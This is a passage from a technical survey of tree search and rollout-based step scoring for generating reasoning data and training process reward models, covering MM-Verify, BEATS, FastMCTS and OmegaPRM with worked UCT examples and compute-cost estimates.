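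Larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones by cross-entropy, which penalizes assigning low probability to the true label. The gain was slight with hard labels, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 already reached 85% with four rollouts. Matching steps to reference solutions did worse, reaching 75.6% at best. *SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes most mislabelled steps to the completer's limitations.

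The completer's training also mattered. When Wang and colleagues removed the questions behind the 160 steps from the training set, LLaMA2-70B's labels became much worse. They concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. But a model that remembers an answer may produce it regardless of the prefix, which would make the estimate a poor measure of the step's value.

### What a trained critic saves and what error it adds

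Once trained on the results of earlier rollouts, a critic can estimate a prefix's value without new rollouts or a reference answer.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, built such a critic from search trees. After a search, a program removes the unfinished branches and checks the remaining final answers against the key. A step counts as good if at least one path below it in the tree reaches the correct answer, which is the hard estimate with the tree's own branches serving as rollouts. The program also records *m<sub>k</sub>*, the smallest number of further steps needed to reach a correct answer. The value of a partial solution then builds up from *v*<sub>0</sub> = 0:

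$$v_k = \max\!\left(v_{k-1} \pm \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1},\; 0\right)$$

with a plus sign for a good step and a minus sign for a bad one. For a bad step, *m<sub>k</sub>* keeps the value it had at the step before.

Along a correct three-step solution, the values are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the third step is instead a miscalculation, the value falls from 0.67 to 0.50. These numbers differ from step values because they reflect how much of the solution is done as well as how likely it is to reach the right answer. On an easy question, a sound first step might have a step value near 1 but gets only 0.33 here. The miscalculation gets 0.50, although no path from it in the tree led to the right answer. The values still rank sibling steps sensibly, but comparing them across depths can favor a nearly finished but flawed solution over a sound one that has just begun.

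The researchers trained critic models with six and seven billion parameters to predict these values. For the first round in science, they took 11,554 questions with worked solutions, had a weak model write alternative steps, and assumed all the alternatives were wrong. The initial critic came within 0.1 of the target on 69.3% of 14,000 test examples. Because the targets contain errors, this figure measures how well the critic learned the labels, not how often it judged solutions correctly. In later rounds, the researchers retrained both the critic and the model that proposes steps on new search trees.

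The same search worked better with the critic than with self-scores. On selected questions from SciBench, a college-level science benchmark, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 20.2% correctly with the critic and 13.7% when it scored its own steps. For the stronger GLM4, the figures were 22.9% and 20.2%. The critic was also slightly better than Math-Shepherd's when used to weight votes among 256 Mistral-7B solutions, scoring 39.0% on MATH-500 against 38.3%. That gap is only three or four questions out of 500, so it is weak evidence about which labels are better.

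A critic's labels contain sampling noise from the rollouts used to estimate them, and the critic may also fail to learn the pattern in the labels. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error for a critic that filters reasoning steps about videos. In its bound on how much the filter improves accuracy, the loss from noisy labels shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts per label, while the loss from the critic's classification error doesn't depend on that number. Both losses grow in proportion to the number of steps. But a critic learns from many similar prefixes and can average out some of the noise in their labels, so a good critic could be more accurate than four fresh rollouts.

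Kazemnejad and colleagues found that rollouts estimated a step's value more accurately than a critic did. They compared nine rollouts per step, their default, with a value network trained alongside DeepSeekMath-7B during reinforcement learning, and took the average of 256 rollouts as the true value. The rollout estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 70% to 90% of steps, while the network's share started low and rose to 65%. If the true value is 0.5, nine rollouts can never come within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most steps must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, where a few rollouts are very accurate.

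The network did worse still at ranking. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of the training, while rollouts did so with consistently high accuracy. Its errors also grew toward the end of solutions, where the text was less like its training data, while rollout errors shrank there because the model's continuations became more predictable. The network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results, so undertraining alone doesn't explain its poor ranking. It could apparently tell easy questions from hard ones but not good next steps from bad ones, and a search depends mainly on judging steps. A critic for a fixed completer has an easier task, however, because the model this network had to predict kept changing during training.

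Better use of the rollout counts can reduce the damage from noisy labels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that the usual training method treats, say, 12 correct rollouts out of 16 as if the true value were exactly 0.75. Their critic instead predicts a Beta distribution, which includes a measure of its uncertainty, and is trained to make the observed count likely. When four versions of this critic were used to choose among 16 solutions to multimodal mathematics problems, their average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than that of standard critics trained on the same data. Some of the gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps.

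A search can also combine the two methods. In ReST-MCTS\*, the model continues the most promising new step for up to two further steps, and the search averages the critic's score for that step with the best score found during the continuation. *ReST-RL* (2025) proves that short continuations scored by a value model give less variable estimates than full rollouts scored by a reward model, assuming that both models are unbiased. The value network in *VinePPO* clearly was not. The proof also addresses the case where there is no answer key. With a key, the score of a finished rollout contains no model error, so much of the advantage of stopping early is the saved computation.

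## The search, step by step

MM-Verify uses the soft estimate as the reward in a tree search. The search starts from a question, its picture and the known answer, and produces a set of finished solutions, some right and some wrong.

### From a question to finished solutions

Sun and colleagues took their questions from existing datasets of geometry diagrams, charts, tables and computer-generated scenes. The question and its picture form the root of the tree. The model proposes *k* alternative next steps, and each becomes a child node. The search scores each child with *l* rollouts, uses the scores to choose which node to expand next, and continues until it has *n* finished solutions.

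```
root = question + picture
while there are fewer than n solutions and some branch is unfinished:
    node = root
    while node has children:                        # selection
        node = unfinished child with the highest UCT score
    repeat k times:
        child = node + one newly sampled step       # expansion
        if child contains a final answer:
            reward = 1 if it matches the key, otherwise 0
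            save the path to child as a solution
        else:                                       # simulation
            reward = share of l rollouts from child that match the key
        add one visit and the reward to child
            and to every node above it              # backpropagation
return all saved solutions, right and wrong
```

The search keeps wrong solutions as well as correct ones because Sun and colleagues were training a verifier, which needs examples of both. GPT-4o writes a step-by-step check of each solution, and a program discards any check whose verdict doesn't match the answer key.

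### Missing settings and a misprinted formula

Several lines of this pseudocode come from standard MCTS and fill gaps in the paper's short description. Sun and colleagues write only that, once they have the rewards, they "apply the MCTS algorithm for further simulation and data synthesis." They don't give a selection formula, a value for *c*, a rule for backing up rewards or a depth limit, and they don't say how they divide solutions into steps or which model ran the search.

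Sun and colleagues also don't report the values of *k*, *l* and *n*, so readers cannot work out how much compute the dataset took. Each expansion takes 12 rollouts with *k* = 3 and *l* = 4, but 128 with *k* = 8 and *l* = 16. They also use *n* for both the number of "rollouts" per question and the number of leaves, so it is unclear whether they also saved the continuations written for scoring. Those continuations are complete solutions, and FastMCTS, for example, keeps them.

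The version that Sun and colleagues published in July 2025 has the same gaps as their February preprint. Both link to a public code repository, which may contain the missing values.

Both versions also print the same faulty formula for a rollout from a node *u<sub>d</sub>* at depth *d*:

$$\text{Simulation Answer} = \mathrm{LLM}\left(\bigoplus_{i=1}^{d-1} u_i\right)$$

The symbol ⊕ means joining the texts of the nodes. The sum stops at *d* − 1, but the upper limit should almost certainly be *d*, because the accompanying text describes the model as answering from the current node. With *d* − 1, the model would continue from the parent of the step the search is scoring, so all *k* siblings would have the same expected reward and the search would choose between them by chance.

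The slip probably comes from *BEATS* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by largely the same group. *BEATS* uses the same expression for the prompt from which the model writes node *u<sub>d</sub>*. The formula is correct there because a prompt for writing a step must stop before that step.

### The BEATS tree

According to Sun and colleagues, MM-Verify's search draws on the earlier methods MATH-SHEPHERD, which scores steps by the results of rollouts, and BEATS, which builds a tree from prompts. BEATS answers text-only mathematics questions at test time, when it has no answer key.

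A BEATS tree grows through three actions, each with its own prompt. "One Step Forward" has the model write only the next step. "Giving the Final Answer" has it complete the solution from the steps so far. "Disambiguation" has it restate the question more clearly. In one example question, someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. It is unclear whether the 150% applies to the purchase price or to the total spent.

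Three pruning rules keep the tree small. The model can restate the question only directly below the root, it can take at most five single steps on any path, and a branch ends when it states a final answer. The maximum depth is 7. A complete path therefore has an optional restatement, zero to five steps and then an answer. Each action produces one child, so if the depth limit counts actions, the tree can have up to 2 × 6 = 12 answers. For all three models tested, 12 was the most common number of candidate answers per question.

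The BEATS tree has so few leaves that the search can visit every one, without rewards or a selection rule. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage over MCTS, which can neglect a branch that contains the right answer. But the tree is small because the model writes only one version of each next step. If the first step is wrong both with and without the restatement, most of the 12 answers build on a mistake. MM-Verify samples *k* alternatives instead, which soon makes the tree too large to search in full.

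BEATS chooses among its candidate answers by back-verification. Qwen2-7B receives the question with each answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The program then takes a majority vote based on these judgements. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Model | One answer | BEATS with voting only | BEATS with back-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 36.94% | 57.28% | 61.52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.80% | 35.17% | 42.93% |
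| Yi-1.5-6B | 30.42% | 42.01% | 51.27% |

Back-verification added 4.2 points for Qwen2-7B, compared with 7.8 for Llama and 9.3 for Yi. Qwen2-7B was the judge for all three, so only its own result measures self-checking. The larger gains for the other two may partly reflect help from a stronger model. Even for Qwen2-7B, most of the improvement over a single answer came from the tree search and the vote.

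Removing the restatement action lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 61.52% to 51.88%, a bigger loss than removing back-verification. But this also removed half of the tree's possible answers, so the loss of clearer questions may explain only part of the drop.

MM-Verify's answer key makes back-verification unnecessary.

### A worked search

The following example search uses invented results and sets *k* = 3, *l* = 4 and *c* = 0.5. Scoring a node counts as one visit to that node and to every node above it.

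The model proposes three first steps, A, B and C, and runs four rollouts from each. Three of A's rollouts reach the correct answer, one of B's does, and none of C's do, so the rewards are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Each step has been visited once, so all three have the same uncertainty bonus, and the search expands A because it has the highest reward. A's three children receive rewards of 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

A now has four visits with a total reward of 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25, so its mean is 0.31. The root has six visits, and A's UCT score is

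$$0.3125 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 6}{4}} \approx 0.65$$

B still has only one visit, so its score is 0.25 + 0.5√(ln 6) ≈ 0.92.

| Step | Mean after 12 rollouts | UCT score | Mean after 24 rollouts | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| C | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.67 |

After 24 rollouts, the search leaves A and expands B because B has had much less testing, even though A still has the higher mean.

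A's first result was probably lucky, and the fall in its mean corrects for that. If the model proposes steps the same way it writes rollouts, the 12 rollouts from A's children are also continuations of A. In total, 5 of 16 continuations succeeded, which gives the mean of 0.31. A step with that value would get at least three successes in four rollouts only about 9% of the time. But the 12 newer rollouts start from only three different next steps, so they give less information than 12 independent ones.

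Whether the search moves to B depends on the backup rule, which the MM-Verify paper does not specify. If the search instead averages the rewards of A's three children and records the result as a single visit, A's mean is 0.46 over two visits. With four visits at the root, A then scores 0.87 and B scores 0.84, so the search stays with A after the same rollouts. It would also stay with A if it kept the best reward found on the branch, which is still 0.75.

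Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to plain averaging in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*. They argue that it can overlook paths that make steady progress toward a goal, and propose adding up the changes in value along a path instead. Their rule limits any single drop to 0.1 and then halves it, so the fall from 0.75 at A to 0.25 at its first child would subtract only 0.05. That may suit the block-stacking puzzles they studied, where the value can measure how much of the goal is complete. With rollout rewards, a sharp drop is often evidence that the earlier score was too high, and this rule would remove most of its effect.

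### How the settings affect the search

A larger *k* makes it more likely that at least one proposed step is sound. If one proposal in five is sound, the chance of getting at least one sound step rises from 49% with three proposals to 83% with eight. But at four rollouts per proposal, each expansion then takes 32 rollouts instead of 12. A small *k* is most harmful near the root, where a set of bad first steps can spoil every solution in the tree.

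Extra proposals add little if they repeat the same idea in different words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, show a search in which one branch had eight visits and a reworded version of the same derivation had one. UCT treated the reworded branch as no more familiar than a branch that used a different method. They prove that if every inferior idea appears in *m* versions, standard UCT eventually loses *m* times as much reward to exploration as a search that shares visit counts across versions. This is a long-run result, but a rollout-based search wastes compute from the start because every duplicate gets its own *l* rollouts.

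Zhang and colleagues share visit counts between similar branches by training a small network on the language model's internal representations. Each time a representation appears, the network is trained to predict a new random list of +1s and −1s. After *n* appearances, its best prediction is the average of *n* such lists. The mean squared entry of that average is about 1/*n*, so the size of the prediction gives an approximate count. Using these counts at test time raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 points for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 points for one based on Qwen3-4B. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) describes another solution, merging nodes with similar meanings.

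The search can vary *k* from node to node. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki et al., 2025) presents a method that chooses at each node whether to generate a new candidate or refine an existing one. It did better than repeated sampling and standard MCTS on complex coding and engineering tasks. Its nodes are whole responses that the model revises using feedback, so the result may not hold for trees whose nodes are reasoning steps.

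The constant *c* sets how much weight the search gives to less-visited steps. In the worked example, the search stays with A if *c* is below about 0.09. Above about 0.47, even C scores higher than A, although all of C's rollouts failed. With *c* = √2, the value from bandit theory, B's bonus exceeds A's by 0.95, almost the entire range of possible rewards. The search would then spread its visits nearly evenly and might rarely get deep enough to finish a solution.

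If *c* is too small, one unlucky score can make the search abandon a good branch. A step with a value of 0.4 fails all four of its rollouts 13% of the time, and with *c* = 0 the search won't return to it while any sibling has a positive mean. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues) describes the same danger in searches that permanently discard partial solutions because of noisy scores. UCT never deletes a branch, but with a low *c* it may not return to one before the budget runs out.

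Gao and colleagues found that UCT often performed poorly because it was sensitive to *c*, and that earlier studies often used the default of 1 without testing alternatives. The right value of *c* also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a setting that works for rollout shares between 0 and 1 could fail for MCTSr's ratings between −100 and 100.

Another selection rule, PUCT, also takes account of how likely the model was to propose each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its score as

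$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where *Q* is the mean reward of step *a* from prefix *s*, *P* is the model's probability of proposing that step, *N* is its visit count, and the sum covers all its siblings as well. If A, B and C are equally likely, PUCT also moves to B after 24 rollouts, with a score of 0.45 against 0.39 for A. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.2, it stays with A, by 0.46 to 0.37. This saves effort when the model's preferences are good, but it makes unusual approaches harder to explore. Sampling already favors likely steps when the model proposes the children, so PUCT applies that preference twice.

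The number of rollouts per child, *l*, interacts with *c*. Doubling *l* from four to eight reduces the chance that a step with a value of 0.4 scores zero from 13% to under 2%, but the search can then expand only half as many nodes for the same number of rollouts. A small *l* can be enough if the search revisits steps, because later rollouts then correct the first score, as they did for A. An underrated step gets that correction only if *c* is large enough to bring the search back to it, so a low *l* works particularly badly with a low *c*. With a low *l* and a high *c*, noisy scores can make the search keep switching between branches.

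Temperature affects both the proposals and the rollouts. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely next word, so all *k* children are normally identical and every rollout from a given child ends the same way. The tree becomes a single line, and every reward is 0 or 1. If the temperature is too high, the model makes more mistakes and fails to finish solutions it could otherwise complete, which lowers the value of every prefix.

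BEATS used a temperature of 0.8. MM-Verify lists 0.3 for its experiments and limits the model to the five most likely tokens at each point. If those settings also applied to the search, many of the *k* proposals may have been close copies of one another. A search could propose steps at a high temperature and write rollouts at a lower one, but its rewards would then measure the model's success at the lower temperature. Rollouts from a step's children would also differ from rollouts started at the step itself, because the children were proposed at the higher temperature, so pooling them could bias the step's mean reward.

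Step size determines how many expansions a complete solution needs. Suppose a solution has 40 sentences and each expansion takes 12 rollouts. If every sentence is a step, the search needs at least 480 rollouts to build one complete path through the tree. If a step is ten sentences, it needs at least 48. Very small steps also tend to change the chance of success only slightly, so their rewards are harder to tell apart. With very large steps, a sound idea and a later mistake can end up in the same node, and the search cannot keep the idea without the mistake. If a step is an entire solution, the search becomes direct sampling.

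A fixed node size may not be best, because some parts of a solution offer more real alternatives than others. In Zhang and colleagues' search, the model writes a short passage after each response from a tool such as a calculator. The program starts a new node there only if the model's next-word probabilities are clearly more spread out than in the preceding text. The search therefore branches where the model is uncertain, and routine passages can stay within one node.

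A depth limit also caps the length of solutions. BEATS's limit of five single steps may be enough for a school word problem, but it leaves little room for the failed attempts and corrections in a long chain-of-thought. A search for long solutions needs either a higher limit or larger steps.

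## What rollouts cost and how many correct solutions they yield

Longer solutions also take more compute to search, because they have more steps to score and each rollout must generate more text before it reaches an answer.

### The cost of one path through the tree

Suppose a solution has *D* steps of *t* tokens each. Expanding a node at depth *d* produces *k* new steps, and each new step needs *l* rollouts that write the remaining *D* − *d* − 1 steps. The number of generated tokens is

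$$k\,t\,\bigl(1 + l\,(D-d-1)\bigr)$$

In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of searched solutions that average 11 steps and 65 tokens per step, or about 715 tokens per solution. With *k* = 3 and *l* = 4, expanding the root requires generating 7,995 tokens, about as many as 11 solutions sampled directly. An expansion halfway down takes 4,095 tokens, and the last one takes only 195 because its children already contain final answers.

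To complete one path, the search must expand at least one node at every depth. Adding up those expansions and dividing by *Dt*, the length of one solution, gives the cost in direct samples:

$$k\left(1 + \frac{l\,(D-1)}{2}\right)$$

In this example, the rollouts use about 45,000 tokens, as many as 63 direct samples would. Any detour adds to this total, and detours near the root add the most.

The yield depends on what the program saves. If it discards the rollouts, it has at most three finished solutions, while direct sampling would have produced 63. Even if all three are correct, direct sampling yields more correct solutions to any question the model solves more than about 5% of the time. If the program also saves the 120 rollouts, it has 123 solutions, nearly twice as many as direct sampling, because the saved solutions share their beginnings.

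The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the number of steps. A solution with 100 steps of the same size is nine times as long, but one path to it takes 3.9 million tokens, which is 86 times as many and equivalent to 597 direct samples. Dividing the same text into 11 large steps reduces this to about 410,000 tokens, or 63 direct samples, but makes the search coarser.

These figures cover only generated tokens. The model must also process each prefix, but a program can store the result and reuse it for every rollout from that prefix.

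In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly a million steps from long chains of thought, using a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to generate eight rollouts per step. This took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, equivalent to 15 days on 64 GPUs, or about ten GPU-seconds per rollout. The rollouts labelled steps in finished solutions and did not guide a search, but a search that scored as many steps with similar rollouts would need about as much computation. Yang and colleagues found it much faster to have a reasoning model judge the steps.

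### How FastMCTS reuses its rollouts

Li and colleagues designed FastMCTS to waste less of the text generated in rollouts. It merges the expansion and simulation phases. The model writes complete solutions from the selected node, and the program splits each one into steps and adds them all to the tree. A node's score is the share of solutions passing through it that are correct. A new node's score comes from a single rollout, so it is either 0 or 1, and it becomes more accurate only if the search returns to that part of the tree.

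FastMCTS can also stop selection before it reaches a leaf, at a node whose score is very high or very low but not exactly 1 or 0, and add new branches there. On an easy problem, branches from an early node give more varied solutions than branches from a late one, and the search becomes close to direct sampling. On a hard problem, stopping early keeps the search from going deeper into a branch that has rarely succeeded.

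The third change is that once a node has more than one visit, FastMCTS multiplies the constant *c* in the UCT rule by the node's score before choosing among its children. Suppose a node has 12 visits and a score of 0.25. Child A has 3 successes in 9 visits, and child B has none in 3. With the paper's default *c* of 1.414, B has the higher UCT score, 1.29 against 1.08. With *c* multiplied by 0.25, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.32, so the search chooses A, the only child with any successes. If no solution through a node has succeeded, *c* becomes zero and all its children tie at zero.

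### Correct solutions per token

Li and colleagues compared FastMCTS with rejection sampling on 46,000 English and 50,000 Chinese mathematics problems, after filtering out the easier ones. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, wrote all the solutions. Rejection sampling made 30 attempts at each English problem and 24 at each Chinese one. FastMCTS ran 16 iterations per problem, generating three solutions in the first and two in each of the others, for a total of 33. The table gives averages per problem, and its last two columns can be calculated from the others.

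| Problems and method | Tokens generated | Solutions written | Correct solutions | Share correct | Tokens per correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, rejection sampling | 27.8K | 30 | 3.46 | 11.5% | 8,000 |
| English, FastMCTS | 26.2K | 33 | 5.88 | 17.8% | 4,500 |
| Chinese, rejection sampling | 18.2K | 24 | 8.15 | 34.0% | 2,200 |
| Chinese, FastMCTS | 17.4K | 33 | 13.70 | 41.5% | 1,300 |

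FastMCTS found about 70% more correct solutions than the baseline on both the English and Chinese problems, while generating slightly fewer tokens. On the English problems, most of the gain came from a higher success rate. On the Chinese problems, more of it came from generating 33 solutions with fewer tokens than the baseline used for 24.

FastMCTS's advantage over rejection sampling is much smaller when both methods generate the same number of solutions. In a test on 300 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, each method generated 25 solutions per problem. FastMCTS averaged 7.95 correct solutions per problem, 10% more than rejection sampling's 7.22. FastMCTS solved 61.7% of the problems at least once, and rejection sampling solved 61.3%. Without its rule for stopping early, FastMCTS solved only 55.9%, so a tree search without this rule can miss problems that rejection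 sampling would solve.

This pattern makes sense because search has little to guide it until a rollout succeeds. It can then branch from that solution to find more. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, direct sampling needs an average of 50 attempts for each correct solution. But if the first half of one correct solution has a value of 0.3, ten continuations from it yield about three more correct solutions, using about as much compute as five full attempts. Search may have helped more on the English problems because rejection sampling solved them much less often than the AIME problems.

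Search may not account for the whole gain, however. FastMCTS also puts a different random set of worked examples before the question for each new branch, which makes the solutions more varied. Li and colleagues credit these examples for the higher share of problems that FastMCTS solved in a separate efficiency test. They describe the examples only as part of FastMCTS and do not report a rejection sampling run that used them. The examples also add computation that the table leaves out, because the text before the prefix changes each time and the program cannot reuse its stored computation for the prefix.

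Rejection sampling was also at a disadvantage because it made the same number of attempts at every problem in a given language. The training sets then used at most 5, 10 or 16 correct solutions per problem, so many correct solutions to easier problems went unused. Rejection sampling could instead stop once it had enough correct solutions to a problem and spend the remaining attempts on harder ones. Li and colleagues did not compare FastMCTS with DART-Math, a form of rejection sampling that takes difficulty into account and is a baseline in *Learning from Contrasts* (2026).

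Solutions that share a prefix are not independent. FastMCTS generated 14% fewer tokens per solution than rejection sampling on the English problems and 30% fewer on the Chinese ones. If the two methods' solutions were equally long, the average solution reused that share of its text from an earlier one. The overlap is probably greater among correct solutions to hard problems, where the search branches repeatedly from its few successes. The 5.88 correct solutions may therefore vary less in their reasoning than the same number of independent ones. Li and colleagues try to limit this by choosing training solutions from different branches first, and they call the effect of repeated prefixes an open question.

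Processing each shared prefix only once can also save computation during training. *CoT-Factory* (2026) used this method on long records of AI agents' actions and reduced a training run from 471 to 86 GPU-hours. Those records repeated far more text than FastMCTS's solutions appear to, so FastMCTS would save much less.

### Accuracy after training

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the English solutions from each method and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 49.7.

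| Maximum solutions per problem | Rejection sampling: solutions | Average score | FastMCTS: solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111K | 52.4 | 132K | 54.8 |
| 10 | 167K | 52.0 | 223K | 54.7 |
| 16 | 197K | 52.7 | 288K | 55.6 |

At the largest setting, the FastMCTS model scored 2.9 points higher than the rejection-sampling model. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 3.9 points, which matches the result after a second stage of training that only the FastMCTS model received. That stage trained the model to favor better branches over worse ones from the same tree, and its average score rose to 56.6.

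The FastMCTS dataset was also 46% larger at that setting, but size alone does not explain the gap. The smallest FastMCTS dataset, with 132,000 solutions, gave a higher average than the 197,000 solutions from rejection sampling, and rejection sampling gained almost nothing from additional data. A better explanation may be that FastMCTS supplied more solutions to hard problems, though the varied examples in its prompts could also have contributed.

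The average is uncertain because it weights small and large benchmarks equally. At the largest setting, the FastMCTS model scored 20.0% on AIME24 and 60.0% on AMC23, against 10.0% and 52.5% for the comparison model. AIME24 has only 30 questions and AMC23 only 40, so the difference is three questions on each. Those six questions account for about three-quarters of the gap in the average. The mean difference on the other six benchmarks is 1.0 point.

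Training on many more correct solutions made little difference on the two Chinese tests. At the largest setting, FastMCTS supplied 502,000 solutions and rejection sampling supplied 305,000. On 69 questions from the 2024 Chinese university entrance exams, the FastMCTS model scored 62.3% and the rejection sampling model scored 60.9%, a difference of one question. On CMATH, a test of elementary school mathematics, they scored 89.3% and 88.8%.

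### Finding the first error by binary search

Someone training a critic needs labelled steps more than finished solutions, and can get many of the labels without testing every step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to look for the first error in a wrong solution. It starts with rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It then repeats the process on the half it chose.

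For a solution with *M* steps, binary search takes about *l* log<sub>2</sub> *M* rollouts instead of *lM*, where *l* is the number of rollouts per test. With 16 steps and eight rollouts per test, the number falls from 128 to 32.

Each test is a hard estimate, so it can be wrong if every rollout from a correct prefix fails or if the completer corrects an earlier error. Either mistake sends the search to the wrong half of the solution. This makes binary search less suitable for long chains of thought, where such corrections are common.

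OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts and searches the wrong ones for further errors. It gives priority to wrong answers that follow a promising prefix, using the score

$$Q = \alpha^{\,1-\hat p}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}/L}$$

where *p̂* is the soft estimate for the prefix and len is the length of the rollout in tokens. Luo and colleagues set *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.9 and *L* = 500. A 500-token wrong rollout scores 0.76 if its prefix has an estimate of 0.75, but only 0.49 if the estimate is 0.125. An exploration bonus then favors prefixes with fewer visits. The score favors mistakes that the model could have avoided, which Luo and colleagues expect to be more useful for training a critic.

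With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled examples, while step-by-step testing produced 200,000. The paper presents this as a 75-fold gain in efficiency, but binary search can account for only about a fourfold gain on a 16-step solution. The rest presumably comes from drawing many examples from the same trees. Because those examples overlap, the amount of useful information probably grew much less than 75-fold.

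Sun, Du and colleagues measured a more modest saving when they searched for the first error in 800 wrong solutions.

| Method | Steps tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.67M |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.52M |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.30M |

Binary search used 45% fewer tokens than testing one step at a time. The saving was limited because the solutions averaged only ten steps and testing one step at a time can stop at the first error. The adaptive version of binary search starts earlier in the solution for hard questions and later for easy ones, but this barely changed the number of steps tested. Most of its additional saving came from varying the number of rollouts per test between 16 and 72 with the question's difficulty, instead of always using 48 as the other two methods did.

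### Choosing where to spend rollouts

The number of rollouts can also vary from step to step. Ma and colleagues start with six per step and add more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. They used 20 rollouts on average for steps with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and about seven for steps below 0.2 or above 0.8. Earlier methods often used 16 for every step. If most steps have values near 0 or 1, as Kazemnejad and colleagues' results suggest, varying the number could cut rollouts by more than half.

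A few unlucky failures can make the program stop too early. A search may still return to the step, but the error stays in a dataset of step labels.

ActPRM and SCAN, two methods covered in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, choose which samples get rollouts at all. Reinforcement learning has similar methods. In Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a small predictor estimates the success rate *v* of each question, and the program favors questions likely to produce both right and wrong answers. For *m* rollouts, the probability of a mixed result is

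$$1 - v^m - (1-v)^m$$

With four rollouts, this probability is 0.88 when *v* = 0.5 but only 0.19 when *v* is 0.05 or 0.95. The rule suits training that learns from the contrast between answers. It would be less suitable for collecting correct solutions, because it gives the same priority to a question the model nearly always solves as to one it nearly always fails. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a method for assigning rollouts one at a time, based on the results of all the earlier ones.

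A search can also change its behavior as its budget runs out. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) multiply the exploration bonus by the share of the token budget that remains, so the search tries many branches early and concentrates on finishing the best ones later. They tested this on answering questions, with a trained critic scoring the steps and choosing the final answer. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens per question.

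| Method | Hardest MATH-500 questions | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated direct sampling | 42.7% | 4.8% |
| Standard MCTS | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 43.4% | 8.7% |

Standard MCTS did worse than direct sampling on MATH-500. It did better on the harder AIME questions, but only by about one question out of 60. Adjusting the search to the budget improved its results on both benchmarks, though it barely beat direct sampling on MATH-500.

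*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search did no better than choosing the best-scored of several complete solutions, although it generated considerably more tokens. The study attributes this partly to the critic, which became less reliable deeper into the solution. Rollouts tend to become more accurate and take less compute at greater depth, so a search that uses them should suffer less from this problem. The argument for using a critic is stronger near the root, where rollouts take the most compute.

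## Whether search gives longer and more varied solutions

Search may be worthwhile even if it finds no more correct solutions than direct sampling, as long as its solutions are better for training. Sun and colleagues designed MM-Verify's search to produce long chains of thought and more diverse training data, but they give evidence only about length.

### The length comparison in MM-Verify

Sun and colleagues plot the lengths of answers from direct sampling and from their search, and conclude that search can produce longer ones. They give no averages and don't say what prompt they used for the direct samples. A model asked to explain every step will write more than one asked only for the answer, so the difference in length may be partly due to different prompts.

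### Why searched solutions may be longer

One likely cause is that the search prompts the model for one step at a time. A model writing a whole solution often combines several operations in one line, and it is more likely to separate them when prompted for only the next step. Direct sampling can get much the same effect with a prompt that requests numbered steps with one operation in each.

The format of the answer also adds length. *Mulberry* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used tree search to write solutions to 260,000 questions with pictures. The solutions average 7.5 steps, with 6.8 for charts and 8.9 for geometry, so length seems to rise with difficulty. However, a sample answer from the trained model has seven headed sections, and only three are numbered steps. The other four are a description of the picture, a rationale, an introductory line and the final answer. If the average counts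 these four sections as steps, about half of it comes from a template that a direct prompt could also request.

A search can also force solutions to be deep. *Leveraging Constrained Monte Carlo Tree Search to Generate Reliable Long Chain-of-Thought* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for answering questions at test time, which gives the model a fixed set of prompts for understanding, planning, reflection, coding and summary. In the rule-based version, every solution must include a reflection, and two steps in a row cannot be of the same kind. A direct prompt could list the same stages, but a program enforces them more reliably.

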